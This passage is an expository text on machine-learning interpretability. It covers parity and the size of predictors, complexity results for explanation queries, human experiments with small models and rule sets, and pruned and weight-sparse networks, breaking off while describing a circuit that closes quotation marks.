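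*Parity* is the extreme case. With ten yes-or-no features, the predictor outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even. Some stairwells work like this, with a switch on every floor and a single light. Flipping any switch turns the light on or off, but knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you tell whether the light is on.

If all 1,024 combinations of answers are equally common, exactly half of those with a yes for the first feature have an odd number of yeses, and so do half of those with a no. Knowing nine of the ten answers still leaves the output at 50–50. A linear formula fitted by least squares gives all ten features a weight of zero, and adding the products of pairs doesn't help, because their weights are zero too. A method that removes features that look useless individually would discard all ten, though together they determine the output completely.

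A decision tree for parity has to test all ten features on every path. It needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests. Written as a sum of products, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, parity looks just as bad. For two features it is

> x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and for three it is

> x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + 4x₁x₂x₃

With ten features the formula has 1,023 terms, one for every possible group of features, with weights as large as 512. But if we code yes as −1 and no as 1, and call the recoded features z₁ to z₁₀, the whole thing becomes

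> ½ − ½ × z₁ × z₂ × … × z₁₀

which has two terms. The product is −1 when the number of yeses is odd and 1 when it is even.

A *decision diagram* is also much smaller than the tree. It works like a tree, except that branches can rejoin. After each answer, all that matters is whether the count so far is odd or even, so the diagram needs one test for the first feature and two for each of the other nine, or 19 in total.

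In English, the predictor checks whether the number of yeses is odd. Most people understand this at once because they learned about odd and even numbers at school. Someone who hadn't could still follow "every yes switches the answer". That sentence also gives each feature's role and how the features interact, as transparency requires, even though the interaction is as strong as possible.

If each of the same tree's 1,024 leaves is instead set by a coin toss, the tree has just as many tests, leaves and features as before, but almost certainly no short sentence describes it, and a judge would have to learn 1,024 separate facts. The two trees differ only in whether their pattern of outputs matches a concept the judge already has. Newton's law is easy for anyone who has taken a physics course for the same reason, because they already have the concepts it uses.

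### Size and the work of one prediction

The parity tree and the parity diagram give the same outputs, and both need ten tests for any single case. They differ only in size. A predictor's size and the work of one prediction, the two kinds of simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, can be far apart:

| Predictor | Size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten features, as a tree | 1,023 tests | 10 tests |
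| Parity of ten features, as a diagram | 19 tests | 10 tests |
| German Credit formula | 56 terms | At most 20 terms |
| Sum of 200 balanced trees with eight leaves each | 1,400 tests | 600 tests |
| Boué's function for 100 points | 1 parameter | Arithmetic with up to 800 binary digits |

The German Credit formula needs at most 20 terms per applicant because each applicant gives only one answer in each category. In the sum of trees, every tree contributes to every prediction, so an applicant checking her score by hand would have to follow 200 paths. With Boué's function, she would have to do trigonometry on a number hundreds of digits long.

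Someone who has followed a decision tree to its output may still want to know which of her answers would have been enough to produce that result, or what she could change to get a different one. Even if the tree produced its output in ten steps, answering such a question may take far more work.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the difficulty of such questions to compare model classes. In their approach, one class is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer can answer that question with less work. They consider predictors with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and illustrate three questions with a journal that uses software to reject papers:

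- *Smallest change*: what is the smallest number of features one must change to flip the output? The author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- *Smallest sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the output, whatever the values of the others? The software might reject any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content.
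- *Counting completions*: if we fix some features, how many combinations of the others lead to a yes? The journal might accept only one in 20 of the papers that don't cite it.

They also study how hard it is to *check* a proposed sufficient reason. In the table below, "easy" means that a method exists whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the predictor's size. For the other entries, nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

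| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Counting completions | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a neural network belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. They believe #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

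A small linear classifier shows why that column is mostly easy. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and an applicant answers yes to all four questions, which gives her 11. We can find the smallest change that reverses the decision by removing her largest contributions first. She still has 6 without a, but only 3 without a and b, so two answers have to change. We can find the smallest sufficient reason by keeping her largest contributions. Keeping a guarantees only 5, but keeping a and b guarantees 8, so the reason consists of two answers.

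Counting has no such shortcut. If we fix a at yes, we can list the eight combinations of b, c and d and find that seven lead to approval. But 40 free features would have about a trillion combinations. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers. Suppose the 40 weights lie between 1 and 10. The total can't exceed 400, so a computer can go through the features one by one and keep a tally of how many combinations give each total. If the weights have many digits, almost every combination may have its own total, and the tally saves no work. So the precision of the weights, which the parameter count doesn't measure, matters here too. An approximate count is easy for any linear classifier, but not for neural networks.

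In a tree, the path that a case follows gives a sufficient reason for the output, but often not the smallest one. Suppose a tree first tests whether the applicant rents, then tests on both branches whether the loan is large, and every application for a large loan is denied. The path for a renter with a large loan includes both test results, though the loan size alone guarantees denial. In general, finding the smallest reason means choosing the fewest features whose values in that case rule out every leaf with the opposite output. This is like choosing the smallest committee with at least one member from each of many overlapping clubs, which is a classic hard problem.

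Counting is easier for trees and finding sufficient reasons is easier for linear classifiers, so which class is more interpretable depends on the question. Every question is at least as easy for either class as for neural networks. A finer analysis shows that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, given limits on the precision of the weights and an unproven but plausible assumption.

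For parity, the smallest change that flips the prediction is always one feature, but the smallest sufficient reason is always all ten features. Researchers usually assume that smaller reasons explain more, and by that standard parity is as hard to explain as a predictor can be.

### Many small trees or a few large ones

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several predictors, usually by a vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, ask whether using smaller or fewer members makes an ensemble easier to interpret. They study the four questions in the table, as well as the calculation of Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

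Even if every member stays below a small fixed size, all five questions are hard in general once there are enough members. The difficulty comes from combining the votes.

Using fewer members helps with trees. A computer can go through every way of picking one leaf from each tree and check whether a single case could reach all of them. Compare two ensembles with 300 leaves each:

> 3 trees with 100 leaves each: 100³ = 1 million combinations
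>
> 100 trees with 3 leaves each: 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations

A laptop can finish the first list quickly, but no computer could finish the second. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard with a few deep trees, as it is with a single tree.

An ensemble of just two linear models can be hard to understand. Suppose one model approves only applicants whose points add up to at least 1,000,000, the other approves only those whose points add up to at most 1,000,000, and both must agree. Then anyone can be approved only if some selection of the points adds up to exactly 1,000,000. Checking whether such a selection exists is another classic hard problem when there are many features and the points have many digits. A judge could fully understand each formula and still be unable to say whether the pair ever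 approves anyone.

The advice about trees has an exception when each tree tests only one feature, because we can then add up the trees for each feature and draw the sum as one curve. A thousand such trees make an additive model like the ones Caruana used, and a judge can read its curves without looking at the trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each may be much harder for her to understand.

### One prediction or the whole predictor

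The questions so far concern a single prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that questions about the whole predictor can be easier. They relax the sufficient reason so that it only has to preserve the output with a chosen probability, say 60%, when the other features vary at random. For the whole predictor, they average this probability over all cases.

Parity with two features shows the difference. Suppose each feature is a yes for 20% of people, independently of the other, and the predictor outputs "even" when the two answers agree. Take someone who answered yes to both:

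| Features fixed | Chance of the same output for this person | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 56% |
| One | 20% | 68% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

For this person, fixing one feature makes the output less predictable than fixing neither. A computer that starts with both features and tries to delete them one at a time will stop immediately, because deleting either one lowers the probability to 20%. It never tests deleting both, which would keep the probability above 60%.

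Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average, whatever the predictor. Deleting features one at a time therefore always ends with a set from which no other feature can be removed, though a smaller set may exist. For decision trees with independent features, this takes a manageable amount of time, whereas Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that the same task is hard for a single prediction. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, the method works even for neural networks.

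For the whole predictor, a judge who demands a probability of 100% gets every feature that ever affects the output, and the number of these features is close to the count used for parsimony. At lower probabilities, there can be an enormous number of minimal sets. In either case, she gets a list of features without an explanation of how the predictor uses them.

### Hard for a computer and hard for a person

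Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim that their measure is the right one. Their results describe how the work grows for the worst cases in a class, but a judge usually has only one predictor to examine. A neural network with three yes-or-no inputs belongs to the column with the most difficult entries, but she can write down everything it does in eight lines. She could never read a tree with a million leaves, even though the entries in the column for trees are mostly easy.

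The worst case may also be rare. Finding the smallest change is hard for large ensembles in general, but SEV⁻ on German Credit was usually one or two, even for the sum of 200 trees. With 20 features, a computer has to try only 20 single changes to typical values and 190 pairs.

The results are most useful to someone who wants software to answer her questions. They give her good grounds to doubt any tool that claims to find the smallest sufficient reason for any prediction by a large neural network, quickly and without ever being wrong. A person reading the predictor herself has different limits. She can't keep track of 400 totals in her head, but she can recognise parity in a page of outputs and immediately answer all of Barceló's questions about it. She also depends on the names of the features. These make no difference to a computer, so replacing them with x₁, x₂ and so on would leave every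 entry in Barceló's table the same.

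## Experiments on how people use small and visible models

Advice to keep a predictor small often comes with a number, usually seven. The number goes back to *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed experiments on how much people can take in at once. In some, listeners identified tones from larger and larger sets, and their performance levelled off at about 2.5 bits per judgment, equivalent to telling about six tones apart. In others, people repeated lists from memory and managed about seven items.

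An item can be large, though. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 1, 9, 8, 9 take up eight places in memory, or two for someone who reads them as the years 1945 and 1989. Miller called such units *chunks*. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that the limit is lower, about four chunks, when people cannot rehearse or regroup what they hear.

Neither number can be converted into a limit on features or parameters. What counts as a chunk depends on what the person already knows, so an estate agent may take in most of the house formula as a single familiar pattern. The experiments also tested memory, whereas a judge usually has the formula in front of her.

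### Interactions on paper

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can handle, a limit that matters for reading predictors. If an extra bathroom adds more to the price of a large house than of a small one, the interaction between bathrooms and size is two-way. It becomes three-way if that difference is greater in the city than in the country.

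The 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. According to the University of Queensland (2005), they had to complete partial descriptions of interactions to match bar graphs. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

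These participants had all the data in view, so writing a predictor down doesn't remove this limit. Halford and his colleagues chose the task because people can't easily split it into smaller ones. But a judge can take an additive formula one term at a time, as readers of Caruana's pneumonia model did. The limit of about four is therefore a reason to avoid complicated interactions, but not to cap the number of terms in a sum.

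Even for interactions, the limit applies to unfamiliar patterns, since most people can grasp parity across ten variables, which is a ten-way interaction. Looking up one case in a graph of a five-way interaction is also easy, because the reader only has to find the right bar.

### Apartment prices with two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people do better with a small formula that they can see. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with help from a linear formula. They all saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

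The researchers randomly varied two things: whether the formula used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The two-feature formula was

> price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature formula kept these three numbers and added six more weights. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used only apartments for which the two formulas' rounded predictions agreed. Since everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, any difference between the groups must have come from how the researchers presented the formula.

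In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group worked without a model. The answers gave three measures:

> simulation error = difference between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it
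>
> deviation = difference between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate
>
> prediction error = difference between the actual price and the participant's own estimate

Suppose someone guesses that the model will value an apartment at $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and settles on her own estimate of $1.1 million. The apartment sold for $0.9 million. Her simulation error is $200,000, her deviation is $100,000 and her prediction error is $200,000.

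As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error. Surprisingly, people who saw all eight weights had the highest, above the groups who saw no weights. They could have calculated the model's prediction exactly with eight multiplications and some addition, but evidently few did, and the flat fee of $2.50 gave them no reason to. A formula with eight terms should still count as simulatable in Lipton's sense, which concerns what people *can* work out, but the number of terms greatly affected what people did when they weren't required to calculate.

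### Following the model

On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors expected people to stay closer to the small visible formula than to the large hidden one, but they found no significant difference. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

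Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale. Those with the small visible formula gave ratings 0.25 points higher than those with the large hidden one, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. A survey of trust alone would have found an advantage that didn't appear in people's decisions.

The group that saw eight weights did worst again. Its predictions were further from the model's and less accurate than those of the other groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but it gave the same result in their second experiment, with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten to bring them closer to typical American prices. The main results were also replicated, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

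### Correcting a gross error

The last two apartments tested whether people notice when the model is badly wrong. Both had one bedroom and at least two bathrooms, and the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was a real apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature formula priced it at $1.19 million, and it was the only apartment for which the two formulas' rounded predictions differed. The other was invented, with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both formulas priced it at about $1.5 million.

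A large deviation is a good sign here because it means the participant has corrected the model. All groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who couldn't. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly $37,000 in the first experiment. In the second, with prices divided by ten, the gap was about $7,000 on a prediction of about $150,000.

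Both gaps are in the opposite direction from what one would hope, though neither is huge. Seeing the formula on the screen didn't help, even though its weight on bathrooms explains the whole mistake.

The results for the apartment with two bathrooms are less clear. In both experiments, visible weights made no significant difference to how far people deviated from the model, but people who saw them had larger prediction errors.

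### Estimating first and advising later

Deviation can't separate someone who moved towards the model from someone who agreed with it all along. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, therefore measured *weight of advice*:

> weight of advice = (change from first to final estimate) ÷ (difference between first estimate and model's prediction)

If a participant first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $900,000, her weight of advice is 0.25, because she has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction. If she had copied the model's prediction, her weight of advice would be 1.

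Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw the apartments again with the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. Revisions did not differ significantly between participants shown the small visible formula and those shown the large hidden one. A fifth group saw the hidden formula's predictions labeled "Human Expert", and this made no significant difference either.

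This time, people with visible weights corrected the errors about as well as everyone else. They had already looked at the odd apartments by themselves, and they could see their own first estimates on the screen when they gave their final ones. In the earlier experiments, the screen had instead shown participants' guesses at the model's prediction, so someone who could simulate the model well would have seen a number that was far too high.

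A pilot for this experiment gave more evidence that people learn a small formula. Participants saw the model's prediction for each apartment before moving on to the next. Those who could see the small formula soon made first estimates closer to the model's predictions, even before seeing them. They had probably started applying the weights for bathrooms and floor area themselves. This helps with typical apartments, but someone who has learned to add $350,000 per bathroom may also do so for a third bathroom.

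### A warning about unusual cases

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether participants who could see the weights failed to notice the odd apartments. Everyone had the two-feature formula, and nobody had to guess its predictions, so the high number no longer appeared on the screen. Half the participants saw the weights. Half of those who saw them and half of those who didn't were also shown a red message on the odd apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

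Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less for both odd apartments. With the message, people corrected more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The difference between the two groups was almost zero for the first apartment. For the smaller one, people who saw the weights still corrected somewhat less, and the evidence that the message closed this gap is weaker.

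Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload, in which numbers on the screen distract people from the details of the case. The message fits this account, but "overload" seems a strong word for two weights and a constant. A milder reading is that a formula draws attention to the facts it uses. This formula didn't use the number of bedrooms, which participants had to compare with the number of bathrooms to see that something was wrong. On either reading, a smaller formula doesn't solve the problem, since this one could hardly have been smaller.

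They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for people's own estimates first, and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them.

### How far the apartment results carry

The participants were lay people who worked for a small fee, used one kind of formula for one kind of task, and had no stake in the outcome. A mortgage lender who values apartments every day might notice three bathrooms immediately. The two-feature and eight-feature formulas also differed in more than size. People with the small formula could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it crude. People with the large visible formula saw a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which looks like a mistake unless one knows that floor area and bathrooms already have their own weights.

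The participants in these experiments also used the model on one case after another. Nobody asked them to read the formula and look for cases where it would fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors did this when they designed the odd apartments. They saw the weight of $350,000, realised that the formula would overprice extra bathrooms, and built the test around that. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Caruana's readers found the asthma term in much the same way, by examining one term without having a particular patient to deal with. A bank could reasonably show the weights to its auditors and hide them from the clerks who process applications.

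### Which kinds of length slow people down

The apartment experiments raised the number of features from two to eight in one step. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of complexity separately. They used sets of rules, each linking some conditions to an output. In one version, the rules matched the weather and an alien's mood to the food it would like. In the other, they matched an alien's symptoms to drugs. The rules were about aliens so that nobody could answer from experience.

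Participants answered three kinds of question. In *simulation* questions, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In *verification* questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In *counterfactual* questions, they decided whether changing one condition would affect whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each output, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. A rule set might define "gloomy" as "rainy and grumpy" and then use the word "gloomy", or it might write out "rainy and grumpy" every time. The table gives the estimated extra time per question:

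| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Going from two rules to ten added about nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, length in only one, and repeated conditions in neither. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of rule sets have worked hard to avoid repeated conditions, and that it might be better to focus on length and new concepts.

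It is surprising that naming a concept slowed participants down, because names make the rules shorter and are supposed to create chunks. Each definition took up an extra line, but with three concepts on average, this would account for only three or four seconds. The rest may be the time spent looking up an unfamiliar word. People can read 1945 as one item because they already know the year, but when they meet "gloomy" in a rule set they have to go back to its definition. The participants had at most 18 questions in which to get used to the new terms, so the result may not apply to a doctor who uses the same terms every day.

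None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so participants took longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, time limits had made accuracy much worse. Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the sample, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use a rule set and had time to do so.

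The kind of question mattered at least as much as the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer a counterfactual question than a simulation question, a larger increase than eight additional rules caused. Their odds of answering correctly were also at most a quarter of those for a simulation question. So someone who can work out what a predictor does with her application may still struggle to say what it would do if one fact were different.

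Participants rated the harder conditions as more difficult, and their ratings mostly followed their response times. Lage and colleagues note that this may have little to do with understanding, since people paid a fixed fee earn more per hour when the questions go quickly.

### The work of one prediction

Rules, trees and formulas have different parts, so they can't be compared by counting rules. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried counting the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. For a decision tree, their method counts three operations for each test on the path plus two more, so a case that goes through five tests takes 17 operations, and one that goes through ten takes 32. This measures the work for one prediction, not the size of the whole predictor.

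The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five inputs called a, b, c and so on. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and sum. Participants then had to say what the output would be if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones.

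| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, the 64% for logistic regression would mean that only about 27% worked it out. Memory can't have been the main obstacle, because the worksheet held every number. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood what they were supposed to do with the worksheet.

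Participants took longer when a model needed more operations, whether it was a tree, a logistic regression or a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for trees, but the other two models covered narrower ranges, which makes a trend harder to see. The largest neural networks needed more than 100 operations. Participants sometimes spent over half an hour on them and couldn't reliably answer both questions. No tree or logistic regression in the study needed that many operations, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from something else about neural networks.

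The study's comparison of trees with logistic regressions partly compares following arrows with doing arithmetic. If a computer did the arithmetic, the logistic regression might be just as easy to use as the tree. Linear formulas are also readable in practice because people have expectations about the weights, but nobody has expectations about the weight on a meaningless input such as b, which is the kind the study used.

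For trees, another survey also found that the work needed to answer a question matters more than the tree's size. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues analysed 98 questions about trees, answered by 69 people. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf that someone needed to answer the question. They note that people usually overlook this factor.

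Even the depth of the whole tree can mislead here. A tree with 16 leaves takes four tests per case if it branches evenly, and up to 15 if it is a chain. But if each test in the chain sends half of the remaining cases to a leaf, the average case takes about two tests. Most applicants would then find their result sooner in the chain than in the evenly branching tree, and only an auditor checking the rarest cases would have to go through all 15 tests.

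### Preferring a longer explanation

All these tests have correct answers, but many claims about interpretability depend on what people say they like, and people sometimes prefer longer models. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate three qualities that people making such claims tend to mix up. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more *plausible* if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable.

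Participants saw pairs of rules that applied to a similar number of cases and were mostly about equally reliable, but one rule was usually longer. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the other did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and a brown spore print. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

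The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. The researchers measured the link between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, so people tended to prefer the longer rule in these subjects. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

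One possible reason is that a long rule reads more like a description. A trunk is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but also mentioning its size, tusks, grey skin and big ears gives a better idea of what an elephant is. Another possible reason is that people misread the word "and". "She invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it apply to more cases, when it makes it apply to fewer.

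Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with people who had passed extra questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms, so misreading "and" may explain part of the preference. But the extra questions excluded more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), and the remaining participants may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

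In a third experiment, participants also saw how reliable each rule about films had been. One rule covered 995 films and was correct for 52% of them, and another covered 55 films and was correct for 53%. The second percentage is much less certain because it comes from far fewer films. Participants tended to prefer rules with higher percentages, but the number of films had no significant effect. Adding conditions to a rule usually leaves fewer cases and often raises the percentage, so this preference can also favour longer rules.

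Whether people prefer larger or smaller models may depend on how familiar they are with the subject. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared pairs of models on two subjects. The students rated larger models as easier to understand for labour agreements, which they presumably knew something about, but preferred smaller ones for the choice of contact lenses, which they knew little about. Two subjects are too few to show that familiarity caused the difference, and the students rated the models without having to use them. In another 2011 study, Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions using models of different sizes. Larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and lower confidence, though these effects were less clear in some parts of the study.

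A rating and a test can therefore give opposite results without either being wrong. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred a model that listed a weight for every attribute and sorted the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis. The doctors could surely have applied a rule with two conditions correctly. But a doctor who would normally check ten things about a patient can't tell from such a rule whether the other eight are irrelevant or the two in the rule stand in for them.

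## Language models trained with few non-zero weights

The trees, rules and formulas in these experiments were small, and most had named parts. A language model, by contrast, uses millions or billions of weights to predict the next *token* in a text, which is a word or piece of a word. Nobody decided in advance what the quantities inside the model should stand for. Some researchers have therefore tried forcing most of a language model's weights to zero, as the lasso does with a linear formula.

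### Concepts and neurons in a dense network

Each *neuron* in a network computes one number, its *activation*, from a weighted sum of its inputs. In an ordinary or *dense* network, almost no weight is zero, and training doesn't restrict a neuron to one concept. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) on French text, (0, 1) on a recipe and (0.7, 0.7) on a contract. Each neuron then responds to two concepts. A judge who sees 0.7 on the first neuron can't tell a contract from text with a little French in it, and any weight leading out of that neuron affects how the model treats both French text and contracts.

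In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mention a suspected reason that dense networks are hard to interpret, called *superposition*. This is the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger network in which concepts have their own neurons and few connections. If that is right, a network trained with few connections might represent its concepts separately.

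### Deleting weights from a finished network

The easiest way to get zero weights is *pruning*, or deleting weights from a trained network. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether this makes an image classifier easier to interpret. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. After each round they counted how many of 2,048 units responded to a concept that people recognise, such as a colour, an object or a type of scene.

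The test compared the pixels that strongly activated a unit with the pixels that people had labelled with the concept. The unit passed if more than 5% of the pixels in at least one set were in both. This threshold is lenient, since a unit that highlights 100 pixels passes for "dog" if the dogs also cover 100 pixels and the two sets share only ten (10 ÷ 190 is 5.3%).

Pruning left the number of interpretable units about the same until so few weights remained that accuracy fell, which happened somewhere between 17% and 10% of the original number of weights. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units still counted as interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey, concluded from this that zero weights make it easier to analyse how neurons connect but may not make any single neuron easier to interpret.

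That left open whether the connections in a pruned network are simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied *circuits*, the parts of a network that suffice for one task. The network was a vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a language model, and each task was to decide whether a picture belonged to a certain class, such as American alligators. Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the network's own decisions when every other node was fixed at its average activation (*mean ablation*).

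In the dense network, a circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100 of 74,160. After pruning 70% or 90% of the weights, the circuits took up between 15.6% and 15.9%. The pruned circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense ones, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups of neurons, but each decision still involved about as many nodes as before.

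Zhang suspects that pruning comes too late, because it removes weights after the network has learned a computation that uses all of them. A network trained with few non-zero weights can instead learn a computation that works within that limit. The study didn't test this on vision transformers, but a group at OpenAI had already tried it on language models.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained small transformer language models on Python code. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its six weights and a step leaves them at 0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 0.05, −0.6 and 0.2, only 0.8 and −0.6 are kept. A weight that was set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough.

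This method limits the number of non-zero weights (the L0 count) directly, as best-subset selection does, but without comparing subsets. Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers this number, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The method also keeps only about a quarter of the activations at each place in the network, a much milder limit than the one on weights.

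The limit on non-zero weights does not apply to one part of the model, a table that records how likely each of the 2,048 possible tokens is to follow any given token. The table has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million. Gao and colleagues deliberately made it dense because each entry has a clear meaning and because the other weights then don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### From a model to a circuit

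To test whether the zero weights made the model easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they then pruned the trained model to the smallest circuit that still did well enough. "Well enough" meant an average loss of 0.15, which is what a model gets if it always gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. A search procedure learns which nodes to keep by minimising

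> loss on the task + penalty × number of nodes kept

and mean-ablates the rest. The nodes are as small as possible. A single neuron that reads from one place and writes to another counts as three nodes (the reading, the neuron and the writing) with two *edges* between them, and each edge is one non-zero weight. The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in a circuit, averaged over the tasks.

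A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted its training text about equally well. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit for a task, performance on that task dropped sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To follow it one needs to know how a transformer moves information between tokens. An *attention head* computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for every token so far. Each token gets a share of the head's attention:

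> share of a token = exp(query × its key) ÷ the sum of exp(query × key) over all tokens

The head then passes on the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

In the quotation circuit, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the kind of mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its kind to the position where the model predicts the closing mark.

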